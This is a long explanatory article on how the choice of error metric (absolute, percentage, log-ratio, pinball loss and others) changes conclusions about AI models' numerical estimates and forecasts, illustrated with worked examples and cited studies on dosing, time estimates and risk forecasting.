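# How the choice of error metric changes conclusions about AI numerical estimates and forecasts

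## How two reasonable metrics can pick different winners

People often ask AI models for numbers, such as how much of a drug to give, how long a job will take, or how likely a break-in is to succeed. To find out how good those numbers are, an evaluator compares them with the true values and uses a rule, called a metric, to turn the differences into a score. Several metrics are in common use, and each seems reasonable, but they can rank the same two models differently.

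The simplest thing to score is a point estimate, a single number with no statement of uncertainty. Its signed error is the estimate minus the true value, so a positive error means the estimate was too high. To get from single errors to a score for a whole model, evaluators nearly always take an average. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, writes the general recipe like this:

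average score = (1/n) × [S(x₁, y₁) + S(x₂, y₂) + … + S(xₙ, yₙ)]

Here n is the number of questions, the x's are the estimates, the y's are the true values, and S is the rule for measuring the error on a single question. Lower scores are better, but the choice of S can change which set of estimates scores best.

### Three models, three questions

Suppose three models answer the same three questions.

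| True value | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 12 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 800,000 | 10,000 |

Real question sets can have answers this spread out in size. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) includes 928 Fermi problems, questions whose answers one can only estimate. Its answer key gives about 5,600 for the number of jelly beans that fill a bucket and about 10¹⁵ for the number of cigarettes ever smoked.

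Most people looking at the table would pick B, which is never more than 20% off. A gets one question exactly right and another nearly right, but its answer to the smallest question is 100 times too high. C's answers are all 100 times too low.

Three metrics for the error in an estimate are absolute error, percentage error and log-ratio error. Absolute error is the distance between the estimate and the true value, in the units of the quantity. Percentage error is that distance divided by the true value. Log-ratio error is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent that 10 must be raised to in order to give that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2. An estimate 100 times too high therefore has a log-ratio error of +2, and one 100 times too low has −2. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, and *Shared Item-Level Error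 Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports this kind of error in orders of magnitude. The table below averages the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs.

| | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error | Mean size of log-ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **16,997** | 3,302% | 0.67 |
| Model B | 66,734 | **20%** | **0.09** |
| Model C | 330,333 | 99% | 2.00 |

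The models rank differently in each column: A, B, C under absolute error; B, C, A under percentage error; and B, A, C under log-ratio error.

Absolute error ranks A ahead of B because almost all of the score comes from the question with an answer of around one million, which B misses by 200,000 and A by 50,000. A's estimate on the smallest question is 100 times too high, but that adds only 990 to its error. Even an estimate of 150,000 on that question, 15,000 times the true answer of 10, would have left A ahead of B.

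Under percentage error, C's win over A looks strange. A positive estimate that is too low always misses by less than 100%, however far below the truth it is, while an estimate that is too high can miss by any percentage. So C's error is 99% on each of three questions, but A's is 9,900% on a single question. A model that answered zero to everything would score 100% and also beat A comfortably.

The log-ratio column comes closest to the judgment most people would make by eye. It treats an estimate 100 times too high as being as bad as one 100 times too low, and it gives the small question the same weight as the large one.

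The right metric depends on the purpose. If the three quantities are dollar amounts in one budget, an extra $990 hardly matters next to a $200,000 shortfall, and absolute error ranks A and B correctly. If they are doses for three patients, the hundredfold overdose matters more than anything else in the table.

Averaging the signed errors wouldn't help either. A's average is about −16,337, which looks like a tendency to guess low, even though its one wild answer was far too high.

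Exact matching, which marks each answer right or wrong, changes the ranking again. A would score one out of three, and B and C would tie at zero, although one of them is always within 20% of the truth and the other is always off by a factor of 100. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else.

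At the other extreme is the rule that Kalyan and colleagues adapted from science olympiads, where contestants lose a third of the points for each order of magnitude they are off:

score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log₁₀(estimate / true value)|)

Here higher is better. B gets 0.97, A gets 0.78 and C gets 0.33.

### The same reversal in published comparisons

The effect also appears in a simulation by Gneiting, which compared three forecasters of a very volatile daily asset price over 100,000 days. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and uses it to forecast each day's expected value. The "optimist" forecasts 5 every day and the "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day, so neither shows any skill.

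The statistician has the lowest squared error (the difference between forecast and true value, multiplied by itself), at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist comes first on absolute error, with 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, and on percentage error, where the statistician's score is about 18 times as high. The optimist comes first when the error is divided by the forecast instead of the true value.

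All of these metrics are ordinary, and different fields favor different ones. Gneiting counted 63 articles in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that scored forecasts this way, and 58 of them used squared error. In a 2007 survey of businesses and other organizations, 9% of respondents used squared error, while 44% used percentage error.

Rankings of AI models can also reverse when the metric changes. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used panels of simulated experts to predict how often AI agents succeed at the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark. A single language model played all the experts on a panel, which saw the success rates of 19 agents and estimated the rate of the twentieth. Llama-4 Maverick had the worst mean absolute error of the five models tested by a wide margin, at 10.8 percentage points against 4.5 for GPT-5.1. But it tied for second place on expected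 calibration error, with 3.0 points, while GPT-5.1 came last with 4.1.

Expected calibration error works by sorting predictions into bins according to their size, then comparing the average prediction in each bin with the average result. Misses in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If a panel predicts 40% for two agents whose true rates are 30% and 50%, its mean absolute error is 10 points and its calibration error is zero. (With only 20 agents to share among ten bins, a gap of one point in calibration error is thin evidence about the models. The ranking flips all the same.)

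### One belief, several honest answers

Another reason the statistician loses under absolute error involves what a point estimate leaves out. A forecaster rarely has just one value in mind, so a fuller answer is a predictive distribution, which gives the probability the forecaster assigns to each possible value of the unknown quantity.

Say a forecaster thinks a job has a 60% chance of taking 10 minutes, a 25% chance of taking 20 minutes, and a 15% chance of going badly wrong and taking 200. That's the whole distribution. There are several ways to squeeze it into one number:

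- The mean is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 41 minutes.
- A quantile marks off a chosen share of the probability. The 90% quantile is the smallest value that the outcome has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding, here 200 minutes.
- The median is the 50% quantile, the halfway point. Here it is 10 minutes.

The question "how long will it take?" therefore has at least three honest answers, and the largest is 20 times the smallest. In Gneiting's simulation, the statistician reported the mean. A forecaster judged on absolute error does best by reporting the median, which was less than half the mean for that asset.

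A list of numbers also has a mean and a median, which is the middle number. If the three-model example used the median percentage error instead of the mean, A's error would drop from 3,302% to 5%, the lowest of the three.

### What depends on the choice

Percentage differences between medical doses depend heavily on the baseline. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, asked the 2025 versions of six chatbots for antibiotic doses for three hypothetical patients with failing kidneys. When an investigator gave the same chatbot the same prompt three times, the recommended daily dose varied by 0 to 1000%. These percentages are measured from the lowest dose, so a difference between 200 mg and 2,000 mg counts as 900%, but it would be 90% if measured from the higher dose.

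The study's accuracy score has a different weakness, which is that it ignores the size of an error. It counted an answer as discordant whenever the total daily dose differed from the one the investigators had drawn from the literature, so a dose 10% too high and a dose ten times too high got the same mark. The results also depended on which source supplied the "true value". Claude tied for second place with 69.3% agreement when judged against the investigators' reading of the literature, but fell to fifth with 27.7% when judged against Lexicomp, a drug reference that hospitals commonly use.

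OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, performed best in that study, with 94.3% agreement. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) cites its maker's claim that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. The article also reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the school caught the tool recommending a dangerously high dose of a heart medication, an error that can occur even when average agreement is high.

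Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also experimented with using simulated experts for risk estimates. Their models of AI-assisted cybercrime needed thousands of values, and one human expert checked the simulated experts' estimates for implausible results. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) listed simulated experts as a possible replacement for, or supplement to, human experts.

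A large error on a dollar estimate may come from an unclear question rather than bad estimation. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the size of ransom payments, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000, which is the average over all victims, but the question was about the average among those who pay. Any metric would have shown a large error. Once the question specified the amount per paying victim, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human experts' median throughout.

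*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had AI agents forecast how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the same tasks. It scored the forecasts by the ratio between forecast and actual time. Fable 5.1 was typically off by a factor of 2.6, GPT-6 Astra by 2.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.8.

Averaging the errors in minutes could have given quite a different result, because one of Astra's forecasts was 80 hours. If that task really took an hour, the one forecast would add about 21 minutes to Astra's mean absolute error, although Astra's median task took 10 minutes. The same forecast would raise the typical factor by 2%.

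A leaderboard, the public table that ranks models on a benchmark, usually doesn't show whether another metric would pick a different winner. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a benchmark's metric is usually a single number, and the model with the best one generally counts as the state of the art. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, looked at 2,298 benchmark datasets and found that only one metric was reported for 77.2% of them. Those figures are old and cover every kind of AI task, most of which don't involve estimating quantities. More recently, the small interview study *The Trust Paradox* (2026) also concluded that single composite rankings often miss what researchers need.

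Reporting more metrics only partly solves the problem, since someone still has to decide which one fits their question. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, whose rankings by success rate and by success relative to cost can differ.

For numerical estimates, the choices come in roughly this order:

1. Which number should the model report: its mean, its median or some other quantile?
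2. Is a miss a difference, a percentage or a ratio?
3. How should misses on many questions be averaged, so that the large ones neither vanish nor drown out the rest?
4. If the model gives a full predictive distribution, how should that be scored?
5. What if it gives a range, such as "between 10 and 50"?
6. What if it gives the probability of a yes-or-no event?
7. How should one score an estimate of how often a model fails dangerously, when the true rate may be one in a million?
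8. Which of these metrics fits the safety decision that depends on the number?

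## Saying which number the model should report

The forecaster in the job example (60% for 10 minutes, 25% for 20 and 15% for 200) has no single best answer until the evaluator says how answers will be scored or which summary of the distribution to report. An evaluator who specifies neither may end up ranking forecasters by how they interpreted the question.

### The best answer under each metric

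Under squared error, the best report is the mean. For any report x,

expected squared error = variance + (x − mean)²

The variance is the expected squared distance between the outcome and the mean. It doesn't depend on x, so the forecaster minimizes the expected score by making the second term zero. In the job example, the variance is 4,479, and reporting 10 minutes instead of the mean, 41, adds 31² = 961 to the expected score.

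Under absolute error, the best number to report is the median. Raising the report slightly increases the error if the outcome lies below it and reduces the error by the same amount if the outcome lies above it. Raising it therefore lowers the expected error only while more than half of the probability lies above it, which stops being true at 10 minutes in the example. If the disaster case took 2,000 minutes instead of 200, the mean would rise to 311, but the median would still be 10.

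Percentage error divides each miss by the true value y, so a miss of the same size counts for more when y is small. Gneiting shows that the best number to report is still a median, but of a reweighted distribution, formed by multiplying the probability of each outcome y by 1/y and rescaling so that the total is 1.

If the evaluator divides the error by the estimate instead, the weight is y. In the job example, this raises the weight on 200 minutes from 15% to 73%, so the best report is 200 minutes, even though the forecaster considers that outcome unlikely.

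### One belief, reports from 105 to 9,490

The gaps get much wider when a belief covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster's belief about a quantity is lognormal (the quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve), with a median of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural-log units. This forecaster is 90% sure that the true value lies between about 85 and 11,800.

| Metric | Best report | Forecaster's own probability that the truth is higher |
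|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3,080 | 23% |
| Absolute error or log-ratio error | 1,000 | 50% |
| Percentage error | 105 | 93% |
| Error divided by the estimate | 9,490 | 7% |

If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the mean of a lognormal distribution is the median times exp(σ²/2), here 1,000 × e^1.125. Weighting by 1/y shifts the logarithm's bell curve down by σ², which moves the median to 1,000 × e^−2.25, and weighting by y shifts the curve up by the same amount. The median is the best report under both absolute error and log-ratio error because taking logarithms doesn't change which value is in the middle.

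So the same belief leads to reports that differ by a factor of 90. Not knowing the metric can also make a forecaster's score much worse. A forecaster who reports the median of 1,000 should expect a percentage error of 267%, while one with the same belief who reports 105 should expect 87%. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would conclude that the second forecaster knew more.

The choice of metric matters little when beliefs are narrow. If the standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 1.5, all the best reports in the table would fall between about 960 and 1,040.

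### How the informed forecaster loses, and how "Mr. Bayes" wins

The same problem explains the odd rankings in Gneiting's simulation of the volatile asset. Each day's price is the square of a random draw from a bell curve centered on zero. The variance of that draw changes from day to day:

today's variance = 0.20 × yesterday's price + 0.75 × yesterday's variance + 0.05

A high price therefore makes further high prices more likely. The expected price equals the day's variance, so the statistician reports that variance. Gneiting added a fourth forecaster to the original three, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows and also knows which metric will be used.

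| | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (1 = 100%) | Error divided by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist (always 5) | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist (always 0.05) | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | **5.07** | **0.86** | **1.00** | **0.75** |

Mr. Bayes has no better information than the statistician, but he changes the number he reports to suit the error metric, and so wins the three columns the statistician lost. Under squared error he reports the same number as the statistician. Under absolute error he multiplies that number by 0.455 to get the median, and when the error is divided by the estimate he multiplies it by 2.366.

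Under percentage error, Mr. Bayes reports 0.0000000001 every day. The price comes so close to zero so often that the expected percentage error is infinite for any fixed positive report, and smaller reports score better. His error is almost exactly 100%, lower than everyone else's, but his forecast is useless. Telling forecasters the metric makes the contest fair, but it doesn't stop the metric from rewarding useless forecasts. Gneiting suggests that businesses reconsider percentage error because it favors severe underestimates.

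### Matching the score to the summary

Evaluators who don't want forecasters tailoring answers to a metric can name the summary instead: "report the mean", say, or "report the median". They then need a metric that fits the instruction. A scoring function S is consistent for a summary if, whatever the forecaster believes, reporting that summary gives an expected score at least as good as any other report would:

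expected S(summary, y) ≤ expected S(x, y), for every report x

An error metric is strictly consistent if only the requested summary achieves the best expected score. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, and absolute error for the median, as long as the expected scores are finite.

Specifying whether the model should report its median or mean narrows the choice of metric but still leaves more than one. Absolute error and the size of the log-ratio error are both consistent for the median, yet they rank models A and B in opposite orders in the three-question example. Squared error and the score y/x − ln(y/x) − 1 are both consistent for the mean, but the second depends only on the ratio of the true value to the estimate.

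A proper scoring rule applies the same idea to whole distributions. It scores a predictive distribution against an outcome, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution it actually believes. Gneiting proves that if you score a summary of the predictive distribution, such as its median, with a function consistent for that summary, the result is always a proper scoring rule.

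Scoring forecasters by the absolute error of their medians may be a weak rule. A forecaster who is certain a job will take 10 minutes and one who sees an 85% chance of 10 minutes and a 15% chance of 200 have the same median, so they get the same score. The rule doesn't penalize honest reports, but it gives the second forecaster no credit for recognizing the risk of a 200-minute job.

### Scoring a quantile

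An evaluator who cares about the disaster case can ask for a high quantile, and the standard score for a quantile is the pinball loss. For the quantile at level τ, such as τ = 0.9 for the 90% quantile, it is

- τ × (y − x) if the true value y is at or above the report x,
- (1 − τ) × (x − y) if it is below.

At τ = 0.9, a report that is one minute too low costs nine times as much as one that is one minute too high. Raising the report is worthwhile until 90% of the probability lies at or below it, and that point is the 90% quantile. In the job example the expected loss is 27.9 for a report of 10 minutes, 24.9 for 20 and 15.9 for 200, so 200 is best. At τ = 0.5 the two slopes are equal and the pinball loss is half the absolute error. (The level itself can come from the relative costs of guessing too low and too high, a choice that belongs with the safety decision.)

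Losses at different quantile levels aren't directly comparable. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting data series, prompts language models for the median and scores them only at τ = 0.5, but scores its specialized forecasting models on the average over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. It acknowledges that this puts the language models at a disadvantage, because a well-calibrated forecast has a lower loss away from the median. If two perfect forecasters held the same bell-shaped belief, the one scored at all nine levels would have an average loss 23% lower than the one scored only at the median.

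### Summaries that no score can check alone

Some summaries have no strictly consistent scoring function; those that do are called elicitable. The average loss in the worst cases, which finance calls expected shortfall or conditional value at risk, is an important measure of risk, but Gneiting shows that it has no strictly consistent scoring function of its own.

A small example shows why. Suppose someone wants the average over the worst half of cases, and consider two beliefs about a loss:

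- Belief A: the loss will certainly be $10 million.
- Belief B: there is a 25% chance of losing $20 million, and otherwise the loss is zero.

The worst half averages $10 million under both A and B. If a strictly consistent score existed, "$10 million" would be the best report under each. It would also be the best report for someone who thinks A and B are equally likely to be right, because that person's expected score is the average of the expected scores under A and B. But the worst half of that person's combined forecast averages $12.5 million, so the score would reward a wrong answer.

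The variance fails the same kind of test. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, note that expected shortfall (the average beyond a quantile) and the mode (the single most likely value) fail too. They also show that, under mild conditions, a strictly consistent score exists for expected shortfall if the forecaster reports the quantile with it.

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of such scores. Here outcomes are gains, so low values are bad, and α is the share of worst cases, such as 2.5%. With q for the reported quantile and s for the reported average of the worst cases, one member of the family is

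score = pinball loss of q at level α + exp(s) × [s − q − 1 + (shortfall below q)/α]

The shortfall is q − y when the outcome y lands below q, and zero otherwise. For any q, the second part has its lowest expected value when s equals q − (expected shortfall)/α. This value of s is the average of the worst cases when q is the correct quantile. If q is wrong, the target for s is usually wrong too, so the two numbers have to be scored together.

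*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that the result allows comparisons only between joint estimates of a quantile and a worst-case average. An evaluator can't use it to rank two models that each supplied only the worst-case average.

Comparing forecasters can also show that a model is worse than an alternative even when it passes a check of correctness. Fissler and colleagues simulated a bank that estimated risk without using available information about each day's expected return, alongside a standard method that used it. Traditional tests, which check only whether the estimates fit the outcomes, tended to accept the bank's cruder model. Its estimates were right on average, given the information it used, but they scored worse than the standard method's.

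### What a "best estimate" from a language model means

Much of this theory comes from weather and finance, where there is the same confusion over instructions. Taggart (2022) recounts in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for a single daily maximum temperature without any policy on which summary they should give. A prompt that asks a language model for its "best estimate" also leaves the summary unspecified. One model may answer with something like a median and another with something like a mean, and for the lognormal belief above, that difference alone would put their answers a factor of three apart.

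The reported number also depends on how software extracts an answer from the model. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a piece of text, often a single digit or group of digits), and so indirectly to every number it could write. Greedy decoding, a common method, picks the most likely token at each step. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that this approximates the mode, the most probable number, which is the best report under exact matching but often not under other metrics.

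In their example, a model gives a product review a 30% chance of having one star, 30% of three and 40% of five. The mode is five stars, but the median, three, has a lower expected absolute error of 1.4 stars, compared with 1.8 for the mode.

They propose sampling 16 answers from the model and combining them to suit the metric, using the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. On Amazon reviews, this cut the mean absolute error of the smallest PaLM-2 model they tested from 0.495 to 0.474 stars. For the largest, the error fell only from 0.294 to 0.291. These are old models, and the trend suggests the gains may be small for current ones, at least on easy rating tasks.

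Greedy decoding isn't guaranteed to find the mode. Suppose a model gives a 45% chance to exactly 200 and spreads the other 55% over the numbers from 100 to 199. If it writes one digit at a time, greedy decoding starts with a 1 and can never reach 200. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) therefore treat the greedy answer, the mean and the median as three separate quantities. They drew 100 samples per data series from Llama-2-7B and trained small networks to predict each quantity from the model's internal state before it had written a digit. The networks' squared error was 0.006 for the mean and the median but 0.015 for the greedy answer. The same approach recovered quantiles, so an evaluator with access to a model's internals might get the right summary without drawing many samples.

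Evidence from language models that grade other models' answers also favors using the whole distribution. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its mode and found the mean more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With GPT-4o on one benchmark, the squared error was 0.118 using the mode, 0.112 using the median and 0.102 using the mean, which is the order the theory predicts.

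However, Song and Bahri (2025) warn in *Decoding-based Regression* that a model can have a tiny probability of writing an arbitrarily large number, and a single such answer can distort the mean of a sample. If 99 answers are 1,000 and one is 1,000,000, the mean is 10,990 and the median is 1,000. Whether to discard the outlier depends on whether it is an error or reflects the probability the model assigns to a rare disaster, which can't be determined from the number alone.

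A more basic problem is that the spread of a model's answers may not match its uncertainty. A model with the lognormal belief could treat "best estimate" as the median and answer 1,000 every time. The mean of a hundred such answers would be 1,000, far below the belief's mean of 3,080. Reasoning before answering may make this worse. Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it wrote an explanation before scoring single responses.

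Combining samples still helps by removing noise. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), taking the median of five sampled probabilities on each of 965 questions generally improved the forecasts and changed some of the rankings among the training methods compared. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) had models predict household behavior such as spending, and scored the numerical answers by absolute error relative to a forecast of no change. Fine-tuning a small model and aggregating 16 predictions per question cut its numerical error by 24%, enough to beat the strongest general-purpose model tested. When a benchmark compares one model's single answer with another's aggregate, part of the difference in their scores comes from the number of samples.

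Some developers build the metric into training instead. Standard training treats every wrong digit alike, so if the right score is 3, an answer of 4 is penalized as much as a 9. *REAL* (2026) describes a method that adds the squared error of the model's expected answer to the usual training loss. This trains the model toward the mean, which is a good choice only if users want the mean.

For an evaluator working through prompts, telling the model which summary to report, such as the mean or the median, is simpler than disclosing the error metric. Disclosing the metric assumes that the model will try to score well. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, consider that assumption hard to justify, since nobody can credibly pay a model for accuracy in a simulation. Naming a summary can still go wrong when the distribution is skewed. Song, Wang and Kong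 (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, cite experimental evidence that estimates of the mean of highly skewed samples can shift toward the median, while estimates of the median are relatively accurate.

That drift matters because you can add means to get the mean of a total, which doesn't work for medians. Ten independent jobs like the one at the start of this section take 410 minutes in total on average. Adding their medians gives 100 minutes, and the chance of finishing all ten in that time is about 0.6%.

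An evaluation can ask for a distribution and calculate the mean or median from it, so that the model doesn't have to work out the mean itself. *OpenEstimate* (2025) has models choose a type of distribution and state its parameters, and its prompt gives the formulas for the median and mean of a lognormal. The prompt also includes a warning against entering 30 as the logarithm when the intended value is 30 dollars, a mistake that would put the median at about 10 trillion dollars.

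## Measuring a miss by difference, percentage or ratio

Telling a model which summary to report settles what its number means, but the evaluator still has to choose how to measure the error. If the true value is 1,000 and the model answers 100, the answer is too low by 900, by 90% or by a factor of ten. Each description corresponds to a different family of metrics. In the formulas below, x is the estimate and y is the true value.

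### Absolute and squared error

absolute error = |x − y|

squared error = (x − y)²

Both depend only on the difference, so a miss of 50 counts the same whether the true value is 60 or 6 million. Both are also symmetric in Gneiting's sense, meaning that swapping the estimate and the true value doesn't change the score.

Squaring gives large misses more weight. One miss of 1,000 counts as much as ten misses of 100 under absolute error, and as much as a hundred under squared error. Squaring also changes the unit, for example from dollars to squared dollars, so evaluators often take the square root of the average to return to the original unit.

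These formulas work for any numbers, including zeros and negative values, but they don't measure how large a miss is in proportion to the true value. If the true value is 1,000, an estimate of 1 has an absolute error of 999 and an estimate of 2,000 has an absolute error of 1,000, so the thousandfold underestimate scores slightly better than the twofold overestimate.

Changing units can also change which model scores best. If one question asks for minutes and another for dollars, switching the first to seconds multiplies its absolute error by 60 and its squared error by 3,600, which can be enough to reverse the ranking.

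Absolute error is especially lopsided for quantities that grow exponentially. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, consider an epidemic forecast that gets the average growth rate wrong by an amount ε over a time t. They compare the errors in the resulting case counts:

(absolute error if the growth rate is too low) / (absolute error if it is too high) = exp(−εt)

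If the growth rate is off by 0.05 per day for 14 days, the penalty for guessing too low is about half the penalty for guessing too high (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.5), even though the growth rate is equally wrong in both cases.

### Percentage error

percentage error = |x − y| / y

Dividing by the true value removes the units, so a 10% miss on minutes and a 10% miss on dollars count the same. The formula also shows why model C beat model A in the three-model example. For positive numbers, an estimate that is too low has an error of 1 − x/y, which is always below 100%, while one that is too high has an error of x/y − 1, which has no upper limit.

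An estimate 1,000 times too low therefore has an error of 99.9%, while one 1,000 times too high has an error of 99,900%. The thousandfold underestimate has the same percentage error as an estimate 1.999 times the true value. Dividing by the estimate instead of the true value reverses the problem, so the error of an overestimate can never reach 100%.

It's easy to get the direction of this asymmetry backwards. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, wrote that percentage error penalizes positive errors more heavily. But forecasters usually define the error as the true value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low, and percentage error penalizes low forecasts less. Hyndman later corrected this in a blog post, *Errors on percentage errors*, and guessed that he and Koehler had been counting a forecast that was too high as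 a positive error.

Percentage error is undefined when the true value is zero and can be huge when the true value is near zero. If the true value is 0.01, an estimate of 1 has an error of 9,900%, even if a difference of 0.99 wouldn't matter to anyone.

A percentage error also needs a zero that means "none of the quantity", as Armstrong and Collopy (1992) point out in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales don't have one. A forecast of 22 °C on a day that reaches 20 °C is 10% too high. In Fahrenheit the same forecast is 5.3% too high, and in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, it is 0.7% too high.

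### The "symmetric" percentage error

To get rid of the asymmetry, Armstrong proposed in 1985 to divide by the average of the estimate and the true value:

symmetric percentage error = 2 × |x − y| / (x + y)

Swapping x and y now changes nothing, so estimates ten times too high and ten times too low both score 164%. The price is that the score flattens out near 200%:

| Size of the miss, in either direction | Symmetric percentage error |
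|---|---|
| 2 times | 66.7% |
| 3 times | 100.0% |
| 10 times | 163.6% |
| 100 times | 196.0% |
| 1,000 times | 199.6% |
| 10,000 times | 199.96% |

The metric increases by 33 points when a miss grows from twofold to threefold, but by less than 4 points when it grows from a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold. It therefore distinguishes good estimates from mediocre ones fairly well, but barely distinguishes bad estimates from absurd ones.

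Whether symmetric percentage error is actually symmetric depends on which misses one wants to count equally. If the true value is 100, estimates of 50 and 150 both miss by 50, but the error is 67% for the lower estimate and 40% for the higher one.

Zeros cause a different problem for symmetric percentage error than for ordinary percentage error. When the true value is zero, every positive estimate scores exactly 200%, whether it is 0.001 or a billion. Negative numbers cause worse problems. Armstrong gave the range as 0 to 200%, but Hyndman points out in his post that the score can be infinite or negative. If the true value is −3 and the estimate is 1, the formula gives −400%, which ranks as better than a perfect answer because lower scores are better. Using |x| + |y| in the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 200%, but then every estimate with the wrong sign scores exactly 200%.

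### Error scaled by a simple baseline

Hyndman and Koehler's own proposal was to divide each miss by the typical miss of a simple forecasting method. For a data series such as monthly sales, the usual choice is the "naive" forecast that the next value will equal the last one:

scaled error = |x − y| / (average size of the change from one value to the next in the past data)

The average of these scaled errors over several forecasts is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). If sales have gone 100, 110, 100, 110, the average change is 10, and a forecast that misses by 25 has a scaled error of 2.5. A scaled error below 1 means the miss was smaller than the naive forecast's average past miss. *HouseholdBench* used a related metric that scored models relative to a forecast of no change.

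An older approach divided each error by the baseline's error on the same question. This goes wrong when the baseline is almost exactly right, because dividing by a tiny error gives a huge number. Dividing by the baseline's average error instead makes this much less likely.

Scaled error works with zeros, negative values and arbitrary zero points. Converting a temperature series from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the scaled error by 1.8, so the score stays the same.

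Scaled error measures a miss against how much the series usually moves, which can be very different from how large the miss is relative to the actual value. Suppose a series alternates between 10 and 1,000, so its average change is 990. If the next value is 100 and the model forecasts 1,000, the tenfold miss has a scaled error of 0.91 and looks like a decent forecast. In a series that stays near a million and moves by 10 at a time, a miss of 100 has a scaled error of 10, although it is off by only 0.01%.

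The metric is undefined for a series that has never changed. More importantly for AI evaluation, it requires past values, and a question about one patient's dose or the number of jelly beans in a bucket doesn't have any. An evaluator would have to choose another baseline, such as a constant guess, and the scores would depend on that choice.

### Log-ratio error

log-ratio error = log₁₀(x / y)

The log error is the same size for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low, because log₁₀(y/x) = −log₁₀(x/y). Unlike the symmetric percentage error, it has no upper limit. Raising 10 to the size of the error gives the factor by which the estimate was off, so an error of 0.3 means a factor of about two.

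Percentages and logarithms give similar results for small misses. Bosse and colleagues show that the natural-log error, which is 2.3 times the base-10 error, is close to the percentage error when the estimate is close to the truth. It stays close to the symmetric percentage error for larger misses, up to a factor of two or three. At a factor of two, the natural-log error is 0.69 and the symmetric percentage error is 0.67. At a factor of 1,000, they are 6.9 and 2.0.

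The logarithm also solves the problem in the epidemic example. The natural-log error in a case count equals the error in the average daily growth rate multiplied by the number of days forecast. Growth rates 0.05 too high and 0.05 too low therefore both give an error of size 0.7 after 14 days, which is a factor of about two in the number of cases.

### Where logarithms fail

**Zeros and negative values.** A log-ratio error can't be calculated when either the estimate or the true answer is zero, because zero has no logarithm. Negative numbers cause the same problem, so the metric doesn't suit forecasts of profit or loss. Of the 557 Fermi test questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič used, 529 had the positive, finite answer that the metric requires. Excluding the other 28 can favor one model over another. Adding a small constant to both numbers before taking the logarithm keeps the zeros in, but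 the size of the constant affects the scores.

Ratio and log errors depend on where the scale's zero is, which is arbitrary for calendar years. Suppose a model predicts in 2026 that something will happen in 2030, and it happens in 2040. The ratio of 2030 to 2040 is almost 1, and the log-ratio error (base 10) is −0.002. Counted from 2026, the predicted wait was 4 years and the actual wait was 14, so the error is −0.54, or a factor of 3.5. Logarithms only make sense for the waiting time, and even then the error depends on the chosen starting date.

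**Bounded quantities.** If a safety filter works 99% of the time and a model estimates 99.99%, the log-ratio error is only 0.004. Asked about the same filter's failure rate, the model would say 0.01% when the truth is 1%, and its error would be −2. The two questions ask for the same information, but one makes the estimate look excellent and the other makes it look terrible. (Comparing odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, gives an error of about 2 in size either way.)

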